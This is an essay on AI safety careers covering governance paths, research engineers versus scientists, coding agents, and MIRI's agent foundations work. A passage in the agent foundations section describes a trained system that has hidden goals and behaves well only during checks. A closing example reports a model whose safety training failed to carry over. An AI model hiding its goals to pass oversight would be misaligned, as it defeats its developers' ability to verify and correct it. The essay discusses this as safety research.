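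Other governance employers also need people, but of kinds that are harder to produce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites unpublished data suggesting demand for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. An engineer can learn the basics of policymaking in a fellowship, but becoming an experienced political operator takes more than a year. Policy research has a different weakness, which is that much research on AI governance may prove useless, according to several experts cited in 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*. This makes the label understandable, though the explanation is an inference from reviews that 80,000 Hours wrote for other purposes.

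The public evidence on hiring is thin. The fullest source is still Sam Clarke's *Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023), which draws on interviews with "a small number" of people hiring at research organizations, think tanks and AI companies, plus conversations with two people about technical work. Every organization wanted people who could develop concrete policy proposals for governments or companies. Few candidates could do this, partly because people who can judge whether a policy would be good overall rarely also know what particular officials would have to do to carry it out.

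Clarke found that researchers were especially scarce for technical questions that nobody had yet stated clearly, such as how good decentralized training (training spread over computers in many places) will become. An employer can't hand such a question to a contractor, because working out what to ask is part of the job. This work is close to the "disentanglement" that Flynn called scarce in 2017, but it also requires machine learning skills.

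Clarke's interviewees also complained that many junior researchers spent too much effort learning who was working on what in AI governance, which is easy to pick up, and too little learning facts about institutions, law and technology. They said weak writing held some of them back. These remarks are anecdotal, as Clarke says, but they are more useful to an applicant than a general report of a shortage.

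The study contains no count of vacancies or applicants and no breakdown by country. A reader asked about differences between countries in the comments, noting that someone highly qualified to develop policy in the United Kingdom could be badly underqualified to do so in the United States. Surveys of the wider field don't supply these figures either. The organizers of the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum asked 54 AI safety experts about talent shortages and summarized answers from 19. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, 38 leaders of organizations working on advanced AI named the training they valued. The Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for European AI policy, came second and GovAI's fellowships fourth, but the ranking doesn't show how many graduates find jobs.

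*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that at least a few governance fellowships had accepted fewer people than they had room for, although most had plenty of applications. This fits a shortage of qualified people, but it also means that a shortage of talent in governance doesn't make it easy to get hired. The review's author was less certain about governance than about any other part of the field.

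### What the other governance paths require

80,000 Hours has reviewed most of the entries that replaced its old governance path. The table lists the conditions and dangers its staff describe for four of them.

| Path | What entry requires | Risks the staff describe |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and strategy research | Research experience above all; some posts require an advanced degree | Much of the work may prove useless, and it is hard to tell which part |
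| AI policy in the US government | Usually citizenship and living in or regularly visiting Washington; many posts depend on party | Tying AI safety to one political camp; implying that someone has the risks under control; suppressing beneficial technology |
| Congressional staffing | Usually citizenship; joining a party; long hours | Making a serious problem worse through a policy with unintended effects |
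| National security | Citizenship for most government posts and a security clearance for many; living near Washington or an agency's regional hub | Lending legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI |

The case for policy research relies heavily on the example of CSET. Its researchers began studying export controls, data protection and cybersecurity in 2019, when few officials were interested in AI, so they had work ready when the government wanted it. They testified to Congress on chip controls, and CSET's founding director became an adviser to the president. Early donors had hoped for this kind of influence, but CSET is a single success, and the advisers chose it as an example knowing how it turned out. As a low-commitment test, they suggest that people considering policy research write some analysis and show it to people whose judgment they respect. If about a month brings no encouragement or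 progress, they recommend looking for a mentor instead of continuing alone.

80,000 Hours has moved away from the slow climb through government that it modeled in 2019. In its newer review, it generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step toward influence on AI policy, because promotion takes too long. It prefers that people build expertise elsewhere first. Political appointees tend to have more influence than civil servants, but they almost always need ties to the president's party and leave when it loses office. State governments act faster and attract fewer applicants, though a federal law could override what they do.

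The evidence that congressional staff have influence is older and partly indirect. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* draws on conversations with four people and on published accounts. One account suggests that an aide who hears of a danger early can put it in front of legislators. Tim Westmoreland, an aide to Representative Henry Waxman, met a researcher at the Centers for Disease Control who had spotted a cluster of fatal pneumonia cases in Los Angeles, all in gay men. In 1982, Westmoreland organized the first congressional hearing on AIDS.

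The staff also drew on studies of lobbyists, many of them former congressional aides. In one study of policy fights, the side with more lobbyists who had worked in government won 63% of the time. In another, lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. 80,000 Hours takes these findings as a sign that current aides have at least as much influence as former ones. The drop in revenue also suggests that much of the influence comes from personal trust, since the lobbyists knew as much about policy after the senator left as before. If so, an engineer who moves into policy may find that expertise alone doesn't persuade people.

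National security work offers a different kind of influence, because defense spending affects what AI companies build. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety in national security* warns that getting in is slow, much of the work is classified, and there may be no colleagues whose main motive is AI safety. Anyone taking such a job must also be comfortable serving US interests specifically, which could be hard for someone who wants to reduce risks for the whole world.

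### The case against switching

Political gains can be lost. CSET's researchers informed the chip controls that are the field's best-known achievement, but Wiblin's list of measures for the new Congress includes restoring them. In its review of government work, 80,000 Hours has the opposite worry, that a harmful policy is much harder to reverse than a mistaken think tank report. Both can be true, since a new administration can quickly rewrite an agency's rules, while a bad statute may last for decades. People who want a lasting result therefore need legislation, which has the least support of any form of policy so far.

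Feedback in policy work is also slow. An engineer can often tell within weeks whether an experiment worked, while a policy researcher may never find out whether a report changed a vote or whether the resulting law did any good. The delay matters more if powerful AI is close. According to Wiblin, many technical staff, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, think companies could hand AI research over entirely to AI systems as early as 2027. 80,000 Hours advises people to prepare before a policy window opens, which can mean starting in a job unrelated to AI. On Clark's timetable, someone who took such a job in 2026 could still be preparing when the main decisions were made.

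Some technical people would also give up their main advantage by moving into policy. *Techies Wanted*, an essay encouraging them to make that move, says that most of the roles don't require an extensive political background or unusually good social skills. 80,000 Hours is more cautious, saying that policy work, as distinct from technical governance research, depends equally on political and bureaucratic skill. It also warns that pay is lower than in industry, that the gap widens with seniority, and that some people will spend more time writing and talking than building things. After several years in policy, they may find it hard to return to research because the field changes so fast.

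The low technical bar for entry weakens the case for outstanding researchers to move into governance, though 80,000 Hours does not spell this out. If a modest degree is enough for many of these jobs, an outstanding researcher will often do one only slightly better than a competent engineer would, and a research team loses someone it can't easily replace. The engineer gives up much less by moving. The switch looks best for people with solid but unexceptional technical skills who write clearly and enjoy dealing with officials, and for the few strong researchers who want to work on the unclear questions that Clarke's interviewees could not find anyone to answer.

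## Research engineers and research scientists

When someone leaves a research team for policy, how much the team loses depends partly on whether they were a research scientist or a research engineer. Scientists mainly choose questions, design studies and interpret results, while engineers mainly build and run the software and experiments. Advisers used to steer most people toward getting a PhD and becoming a research scientist. Later, they told good programmers that safety teams wanted them even without a PhD. AI systems that write code have now put that later advice in doubt.

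### One experiment from question to publication

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic's interpretability team published in May 2024, needed both research scientists and research engineers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Studying single artificial neurons had told them little, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. In 2023 the team had broken down the activity of a tiny one-layer model into units called features, many of which respond to something a person can recognize. The new question was whether this method would work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling. Choosing this question was a scientist's decision, and a risky one, because months of work might have shown only that the method works on tiny models.

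The team trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a large dictionary of features while using only a few at a time. If x is the list of numbers inside the model at one moment, x̂ the reconstruction, fᵢ the strength of feature i and dᵢ its direction, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows as more features activate or as they activate more strongly. Raising λ therefore tends to produce features that are easier to interpret but capture less of what the model was doing. Researchers have to choose λ, the layer to study and the size of the dictionary. The team chose a middle layer and trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

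The engineers then had to make it run. If the autoencoder learns from 10 billion words or word fragments, and the model holds 8,000 two-byte numbers for each, the data take up 160 terabytes. These sizes are invented for illustration. Engineers need to shuffle the data thoroughly before training because neighboring words in a document produce similar activity, but no ordinary machine can hold 160 terabytes in memory. A member of the Anthropic team wrote that the paper would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers. The remark is in the comments on *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), a hiring study by the research training program MATS.

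Once the team had the features, the scientists had to find out what they meant. One feature activated for the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in several languages. That was only a correlation, so the team set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A scientist's job is to think of that test, and an engineer's is to build the tool that can change one feature while the model is running.

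When a result looks wrong, finding the cause can take the skills of both jobs. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never switched on, which might reflect the model or a fault in the training. A scientist who couldn't read the code might have mistaken a shuffling bug for evidence that the method fails on large models, and an engineer who couldn't tell a good feature from a bad one might never have noticed the bug. The paper's list of contributions puts infrastructure, tools and "core algorithmic work" under one heading.

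In its career review *AI safety technical research*, 80,000 Hours now draws a slightly different line, between research leads, who propose projects, manage a team and set its direction, and contributors, who carry out the research and are often engineers. 80,000 Hours thinks leads are probably more valuable in general, but that personal fit matters more than the choice between the two roles. Leads do less programming and need more "research taste", which *TastyBench* defines as the intuition and judgment behind a researcher's open-ended decisions. *TastyBench* divides it into strategic taste, for picking good problems, and tactical taste, for designing experiments and reading their results.

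### How engineers got their own advice

Early guidance leaned toward the doctorate. 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* lists a June 2017 review of machine learning PhDs. In November 2018 it added a guide for engineers by Catherine Olsson, then at Google Brain. Olsson argued that some safety questions call for coding experiments rather than abstract mathematics, so research teams were hiring software engineers. The title of a podcast episode with Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, an engineer at OpenAI, included the question "PhD or programming?"

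Three years later, the usual first step was still a machine learning PhD at a good school, according to *AI Safety researcher career review*, which Todd posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on November 23, 2021. Engineers could instead do a master's degree or train in industry. The review called engineering "a good alternative" for people who did not want to be research scientists, which made it sound like a second choice. Its examples were more encouraging. Ziegler had left a PhD at Stanford, prepared for six weeks and got the job at OpenAI, whereas finishing the degree might have taken six years. Chris Olah, who went on to lead Anthropic's interpretability research, had no degree. However, the staff picked these people because things had gone well for them, and 80,000 Hours did not report how many others had tried the same thing and failed.

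One reader commented that the advice about PhDs might already be out of date and asked for more on what a student gives up by starting one if powerful AI could arrive soon.

That same month Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, published *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021). He wrote that a shortage of engineers was holding back Anthropic's safety work and that several other organizations had told him the same. He said that anyone who could write a substantial addition to a major machine learning library should expect an interview. Jones was recruiting, so he had a reason to make the shortage sound urgent, but he also knew what his team lacked. The shortage probably arose because safety researchers had begun to experiment on large language models, which take far more engineering than small ones.

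80,000 Hours moved technical research to the top of its list in March 2022. The only reason Todd gave in his thread, *Which career paths are highest-impact?*, was that demand for "AI technical safety engineers" seemed to have risen significantly over the last few years, and he gave no figures. Todd then referred readers to the career review. Four months earlier, it had advised most of them to start with a PhD, which would have kept them in graduate school during the shortage of engineers.

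In the 2023 edition of its review, 80,000 Hours told strong software engineers that they could apply for contributor jobs right away, even without a background in machine learning, and kept the PhD as practically the default for future research leads. The current edition contains the same advice in nearly the same words. In his list of jobs on Cold Takes, Karnofsky likewise writes that safety researchers and engineers need technical ability but not necessarily experience with AI.

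### What employers told MATS

MATS places aspiring researchers with experienced mentors, and it has twice asked the field's employers whom they want to hire. For the 2024 study its staff held 31 anonymous interviews of 30 to 120 minutes with senior researchers, leaders of organizations, funders and others. They sorted researchers into three types:

- Connectors develop original ideas and link theory to experiments. Many of them start research agendas.
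- Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Most research engineers are close to this type.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but are at their best managing people and projects or communicating.

Safety teams at the largest AI companies wanted iterators most, because they had a long backlog of experiments. Organizations with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators most, and most of them already had a founder with a vision and did not want another. Organizations with 10 to 30 people wanted amplifiers most. Hardly any organizations were looking for connectors, although many MATS applicants hoped to become one. One interviewee told MATS that another "big ideas" person would need to have really good ideas to be worth hiring.

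This seems a reliable enough guide to vacancies in 2024, but it's a weaker guide to what the field needed. A commenter pointed out that asking existing organizations how many connectors they want is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. New agendas often become new organizations, which didn't yet exist when the interviews took place. MATS acknowledged that it had deliberately said little about founders. It also had too little data on governance organizations to include them, and its interviewees disagreed about future needs.

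The commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the team most needed to hire managers. One of the study's contributors thought this was compatible with the study's finding, because each manager lets a team take on five to ten more iterators. Without a manager, the team would get little use from the extra iterators.

Management became the main finding in the next study, published in 2026. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Technical organizations had plenty of talented junior applicants but not enough senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the quality drops, so employers waited for candidates who needed little supervision, even when they had money for more staff. Some large organizations were exceptions because they had the capacity to grow but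 could not get permission for new posts.

The shortage also changed how employers hired. They could not risk a mistake, so they relied mostly on their own experience of working with a candidate or on that of a trusted colleague. Academic references counted for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Even a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision.

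Teichman describes the study as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. He did all the interviews and analysis himself, so no second person had to agree with his interpretation, and he spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. MATS also runs a fellowship, so it has a stake in the conclusion that fellowships are a crucial source of recruits. The claim that supervisors are scarce is more convincing, because 80,000 Hours also blames a lack of managers for the difficulty of getting a technical job, although the two organizations talk to many of the same people.

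When a reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 predictions held up, Teichman said MATS had not formally done so. His impression was that the three types still made sense but the emphasis was shifting. Companies still wanted iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace their skills within a few years.

### Whether coding agents reverse the advice

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct software with little help, may take over the engineer's work. AI is also getting better at the scientist's work, which weakens the case for training as a scientist instead.

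*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the two separately. A "Researcher", either a human expert or a model, proposed experiments and interpreted the results but wrote no code. A "Coder", always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran each experiment on a single chip. The eight tasks included choosing training data, modeling human preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of chip time.

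Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much chip time AI models and human experts needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it would need about 17 hours of chip time to match a result that took an expert 40. It cost $282 per attempt on average, against $9,123 for an expert. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and results on individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude, so the average is a poor guide to any one task. The 24 experts were spread over eight tasks, with at least two on each, and the model did not beat the best expert attempt on every task.

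The experts ran all their experiments without writing any of the code, which may matter more to an engineer than the 2.3 figure. A scientist no longer needs an engineer to test an idea if the project fits on one chip. *Scaling Monosemanticity* would not have fit on one chip, though, and the test included no project that large.

For research scientists, the result covers only tactical taste, because Jaffe and Sherburn gave every Researcher a fixed problem with a clear score, so nobody had to decide which problem was worth solving. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also reviewed transcripts and found that models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts began by measuring how much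 scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. This doesn't show that scientists are safe, because the human experts' submissions contained none either. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed a known component. A 40-hour task may be too short for anyone to invent a new one.

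The best evidence on strategic taste in safety work comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety proposals was better and then put the same 92 pairs to models. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and an estimated 77% for another researcher. Newer models may well have narrowed that gap since August. The test measures agreement with experts, who could all be wrong about which proposals would have worked. In a discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators said that such tests are easier to build for research with clear measures of success. Models may therefore improve fastest at judging that kind of research.

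Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes in its everyday engineering still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That percentage alone can't settle whether the company will need as many engineers, because it is a share of changes, not of working hours. Suppose a typical change once took an engineer five hours, and now takes half an hour of steering in 88% of cases and no time in the rest. The average falls to 0.44 hours, so the company would need about eleven times as many changes to keep the same number of engineers busy. It might want that many, since cheaper experiments make more of them worth running.

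Interviewees told MATS that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than junior ones, because they notice when generated code is badly designed. Juniors often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more who can judge results, set priorities and direct AI systems. In 2024 MATS had suggested that if two applicants scored equally on a programming test, the one who finished faster was the stronger iterator. Now that AI agents write much of the code, coding speed is a poor reason to hire someone.

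Neither *TasteVal* nor the DeepMind figure provides much evidence about management. No task in *TasteVal* required working with others in real time, and a person who steers code changes may not be supervising colleagues. Agents could ease the shortage of supervisors if senior researchers direct them instead of training juniors. That would get more research done now but leave fewer people able to lead it in five years. Newcomers would be harmed most, because they would lose the jobs in which today's senior people developed their judgment.

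So agents have reversed part of the old advice. Being a fast, competent programmer may have been enough to make someone scarce in 2021, but it no longer is. That doesn't mean the same person should now do a PhD.

### A PhD or an engineering job

The best argument for a PhD is that it gives people years of practice choosing their own questions, the skill AI has been slowest to match and that employers say they cannot find. Professors need the degree, as do some researchers outside universities. 80,000 Hours adds that the vast majority of research leads have one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of today's leads trained when a PhD was the standard way in. Some large companies also distinguish less and less between contributors and leads, so a contributor can move up without the degree.

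A PhD has well-known drawbacks. It takes four to six years, can be lonely, and depends heavily on a supervisor whom the student may barely know beforehand. Getting into a top-20 machine learning program probably takes a first-author workshop paper and a supporting role on a major conference paper. Employers also distrust academic references, so a student whose supervisor is unknown in AI safety could finish with an excellent recommendation that carries little weight in the field.

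80,000 Hours says the decision to do a PhD shouldn't depend much on when powerful AI arrives, because students can do useful research during the degree, fit usually matters more than the delay, and dropping out is relatively easy. Its staff already argued this in 2023, when they thought it plausible that transformative AI would arrive by the end of the 2030s. The points about useful research and dropping out still hold, but the one about delay is weaker now. Someone who starts in the fall of 2027 will finish between 2031 and 2033, by which time every change that employers described to MATS should have happened. A PhD is therefore a poor choice for someone who mainly wants the title. It makes most sense for someone with a good supervisor and a topic that matters for safety, who would be glad to have done the first two years even if they never finished.

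Engineering remains a good way into AI risk work for people who can get experience on large systems. MATS found that researchers at the leading AI companies explore new safety methods while other staff build them into products. A change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. People cannot learn this work outside those companies, which mostly fill the jobs with engineers they already employ. Someone hired for ordinary engineering could move into safety work later, though 80,000 Hours warns that jobs that advance AI's abilities may do harm.

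The tests engineers have used to judge their own readiness need updating. 80,000 Hours still quotes Google DeepMind's rough standard for research engineers of reproducing a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. It also quotes an Anthropic hiring manager who would interview anyone able to add a complex feature to a major library in a few weeks. With a coding agent, both tasks should take much less time and be weaker evidence of the person's skill. A better test now might be to have an agent reproduce the paper and then find the agent's mistakes.

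Most newcomers don't need a PhD to get started. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists funded programs for people outside the usual academic and company pipelines, and most of these programs state that applicants need neither a PhD nor earlier machine learning publications. Getting a job after a program is harder. One reader of the 2026 MATS study asked where juniors should go to build experience if safety organizations have no room for them. For engineers, 80,000 Hours suggests a large technology company or a promising startup. This is sensible as long as those employers keep hiring juniors, but AI agents may be changing that too.

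### Why technical research has no bottleneck label

80,000 Hours did not explain why technical research lacked the "key bottleneck" label in June 2026. The most likely reason is a shortage of supervisors. Suppose a team has two senior researchers who can each supervise four people, and a hundred people apply for the eight places. Another applicant as good as the eighth-best adds nothing, and a better one adds only the difference between the two. A third supervisor would create four more places. One contributor to the 2024 MATS study estimated that a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees, if the organization could not otherwise have hired those people.

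Several of the labels went to work that creates such places. Experts told 80,000 Hours that senior management and operations jobs at AI safety organizations were significant bottlenecks, and the review of those jobs calls for people who have already helped nonprofits or startups grow. Fieldbuilding also has a label. *Building the field of AI safety* argues that most people with the right skills are drawn to research or policy, leaving too few for other work. Ryan Kidd of MATS made a similar point on the podcast Into AI Safety, calling amplifiers the field's low-hanging fruit.

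80,000 Hours nevertheless gives technical research the same "recommended" rating as technical governance. Part of the reason is that an experienced manager from another industry can run an organization but usually can't tell a junior researcher that an experiment is badly designed. The people who can are technical researchers, nearly all of whom started in junior roles. The rating covers both a crowded entry level and a severe shortage of senior people. An established scientist who could lead a team may therefore be as scarce as anyone in the labeled paths, while a new graduate will face much more competition than the rating suggests.

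## Theoretical work on agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what a goal-directed agent is and how such an agent should reason. It requires no AI model, whereas research engineers and most research scientists in AI safety run experiments on existing models. The work began largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. 80,000 Hours counts it as part of technical safety research, so its decline doesn't appear in the numbered lists.

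### An agent that takes the smaller bill

Standard theories of rational choice place the agent outside the world it acts on, like a person playing a video game, who has to understand the game but never has to predict himself. A real machine is part of its world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what goes wrong when such a machine reasons about its own choices. Its simplest example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that wants only money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill.

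Suppose the agent is a program that knows its own code and the rules of its simple world, where it gets whichever bill it takes. Before acting, it looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time to search, the program always takes the $5, even though the procedure seems foolproof.

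To see why, let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose a proof of P exists. The agent will eventually find it, see that 5 is more than 0, and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent does not take the $10.
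4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own proof system is strong enough to establish this.
5. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. In symbols, □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "it is provable that". A proof of P therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

The second half of P is true only because the agent acted on it. More thinking doesn't help, since the proof contains no error.

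Probabilities pose a similar problem. An agent would normally calculate the probability of outcome B given action A as P(A and B)/P(A), but if it is certain that it won't do A, this is 0/0. If it has a little doubt, the fraction is defined, but the answer still may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that could turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects a right turn to go badly because it would have to be broken to make one, so it always turns left. Making the agent occasionally try each action at random gives it real experience, but a random act can have different consequences from a habit. If an employer can read a security guard's code, the guard might get away with one random theft, but a settled policy of stealing would get it fired.

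Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that nobody can yet write down how a good reasoner considers an action it won't take. They aren't worried that future machines will fail to take the $10, which people do without difficulty.

### The case for theory first

*MIRI posts its technical research agenda* quotes a passage in which MIRI's researchers argued that theoretical work done now would make it easier to design aligned systems later. Two other problems that Demski and Garrabrant describe have a clearer connection with safety. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor has to trust something it cannot fully check. And a search through a rich enough space of programs may turn up one that has goals of its own and a reason to look aligned. Developers already rely on this kind of search when they train a system that nobody understands and then check whether it does what they wanted.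 If the system has a reason to behave well during the checks, passing them proves little. On this view, nobody can know that a powerful system is safe without a theory of what kinds of agents such a search produces.

The argument shows that good test results can mislead, but not that a theory of agents is the only remedy, since interpretability researchers hope to find hidden goals by looking inside the model. The theory would also have to apply to the systems companies actually build, which have little in common with a program that searches for proofs about itself. Demski and Garrabrant answer such complaints by comparing themselves to theoretical computer scientists, who learn things that matter for real programs by studying models nobody would run.

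Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called the aim "deconfusion" in a November 2018 update, which Bensinger (2018) linked to on the forum LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*. Deconfusion meant becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares's example was infinity. His ideas about it at age ten were muddled, as were those of the best mathematicians in 1700, but at twenty he could think about it clearly because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts. The example is a good illustration of what the work could achieve, but it also suggests that progress could be discouragingly slow, because Georg Cantor did not produce those concepts until the 1870s.

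### What the guides recommended

80,000 Hours was less enthusiastic than MIRI's own recruiters. The summary of its early guide, *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015), drew on conversations with the head of MIRI, among others. It listed enjoying philosophical questions as part of personal fit and included a role for philosophers as well as mathematicians. But it didn't single out MIRI or agent foundations, and it reported a shortage of researchers particularly at organizations with strong academic ties. It also warned that joining the field was a professional risk because academics did not yet respect it.

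By November 2021 the *AI safety researcher career review* listed university centers and AI companies as places to work. It mentioned MIRI separately, describing its perspective and agenda as "unconventional" compared with those of the other organizations. The review recommended a machine learning PhD, which is an indirect way to prepare for work on Löb's theorem.

MIRI itself made the stronger appeal for recruits. Its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) promoted Soares's update partly as an explanation of why more people should join the team than readers might think. Someone who took that advice could have spent two years on research that MIRI's leaders then abandoned.

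### MIRI changes direction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. Malo Bourgon writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that agent foundations became MIRI's focus in 2013.

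In 2017 MIRI began a second program that involved much more engineering. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* presented it as an addition to the agent foundations work, which continued. Soares hoped to find a practical basis for AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that developers use to train today's models.

MIRI kept the results private by default. Soares argued that insights about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that researchers who expected to publish were avoiding whole areas of thought for that reason. Readers on LessWrong mostly sympathized but pointed out problems the secrecy would cause for people outside MIRI. One noted that young people who might join MIRI in five years were learning the subject, and testing their fit for it, by reading what MIRI published. Another was planning a dissertation on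 a related topic and worried about duplicating MIRI's unpublished results.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that some staff on the project were leaving and others were trying to rescue it. Money was not the immediate problem, since Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $4.38 million that year, against spending of just over $7.4 million.

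This assessment concerned the program begun in 2017, though people sometimes take it as MIRI's verdict on agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI praised two pieces of theory from 2020. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a way to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering.

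The larger change came in 2023, when MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers.

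One staff member disagreed in a note to Bourgon's update, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater advantage and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards. A reader of the update on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would succeed in discouraging people from technical research.

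### Why fewer people recommend it

Language models gave empirical researchers something to test, which made empirical work much more attractive relative to theory. They also made theories about very different kinds of AI harder to apply. But they do not seem to have started MIRI's retreat. MIRI (2024) dates the first cuts to its alignment research to late 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and its leaders blamed slow progress at the time. Language models probably had more effect on newcomers, who could now join a team with a long list of experiments to run.

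Theoretical work can also go untested. Max Harms of MIRI has worked out a theory of an AI whose only goal is to defer to its human operators. In the notes to a podcast episode with Harms recorded in October 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that essentially no empirical work had followed, not even a benchmark or a training run. People could try this with current models, so a lack of tests isn't always due to the theory itself.

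There is good evidence that results came slowly, but it is easy to overstate. Bourgon's update said that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. MIRI's researchers were also poor at predicting where progress would come. MIRI's *2018 Research Plans and Predictions* (2018) says that for 2016 they had expected significant progress on how a system could learn human values and tolerate errors, and little on how to trust agents smarter than oneself, but the opposite happened. However, an employee giving a personal opinion in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Both assessments could be right, because concepts that clarify discussion may still be far from a usable design. Outsiders can't judge the private work.

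The shortage of jobs and mentors matters most to someone deciding what to do next. In its review of technical research, 80,000 Hours places theoretical and empirical work at two ends of a spectrum and says people with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science will probably fit the theoretical end. But it also says that theory has fewer jobs, especially for people who don't lead projects, and that most of the junior ones are probably in universities. Most of the review's practical advice is about learning to program and getting an engineering job. Its examples of theory include methods for getting a model to report what it knows, and it gives MIRI one sentence in a list of organizations.

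Agent foundations probably couldn't train and employ 30 newcomers, the minimum for a place on 80,000 Hours' list, but that doesn't show that theory is less valuable. MIRI's secrecy and the later breakup of its team made the field harder to enter, because they left fewer published results to learn from and no obvious place to apply.

Shorter forecasts are the strongest reason for the decline. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in the fall of 2023, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. In a simple model where powerful AI has the same chance of arriving every year, with a median of m years from now, a project that takes t years finishes before it arrives with probability 2^(−t/m). The project lengths in the table are invented.

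| Median arrival of powerful AI | Two-year experiment finishes first | 15-year theory finishes first | Same theory in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 95% | 71% | 93% |
| 9 years | 86% | 31% | 79% |
| 3 years | 63% | 3% | 50% |

With a median timeline of 30 years, the long theory project needs to be only about a third more valuable than the experiment to be the better choice. At nine years it must be almost three times as valuable, and at three years about 20 times. A successful pause would strengthen the case for the theory project by lengthening the timeline, which is why MIRI still described research as worth funding after it turned to policy. Faster theory work would also strengthen it, and the last column of the table shows that the project could then be a reasonable choice even with a three-year median.

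### The reply, and what AI changes

Geoffrey Irving has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute. In June 2026 he told Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, though he hopes it will take longer. He thinks the AI companies' plans for controlling it might work, but he objects that all their evidence comes from models still below human level in important respects. He expects a sharp change when models become better than the people supervising them.

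Irving's example was Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. Its developers had trained it fairly successfully to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Its good behavior had not carried over to a new domain, and the move to superintelligence would be a much bigger step. If an experiment produces a weak model, the company can notice and try again, but a serious enough alignment failure might be irreversible.

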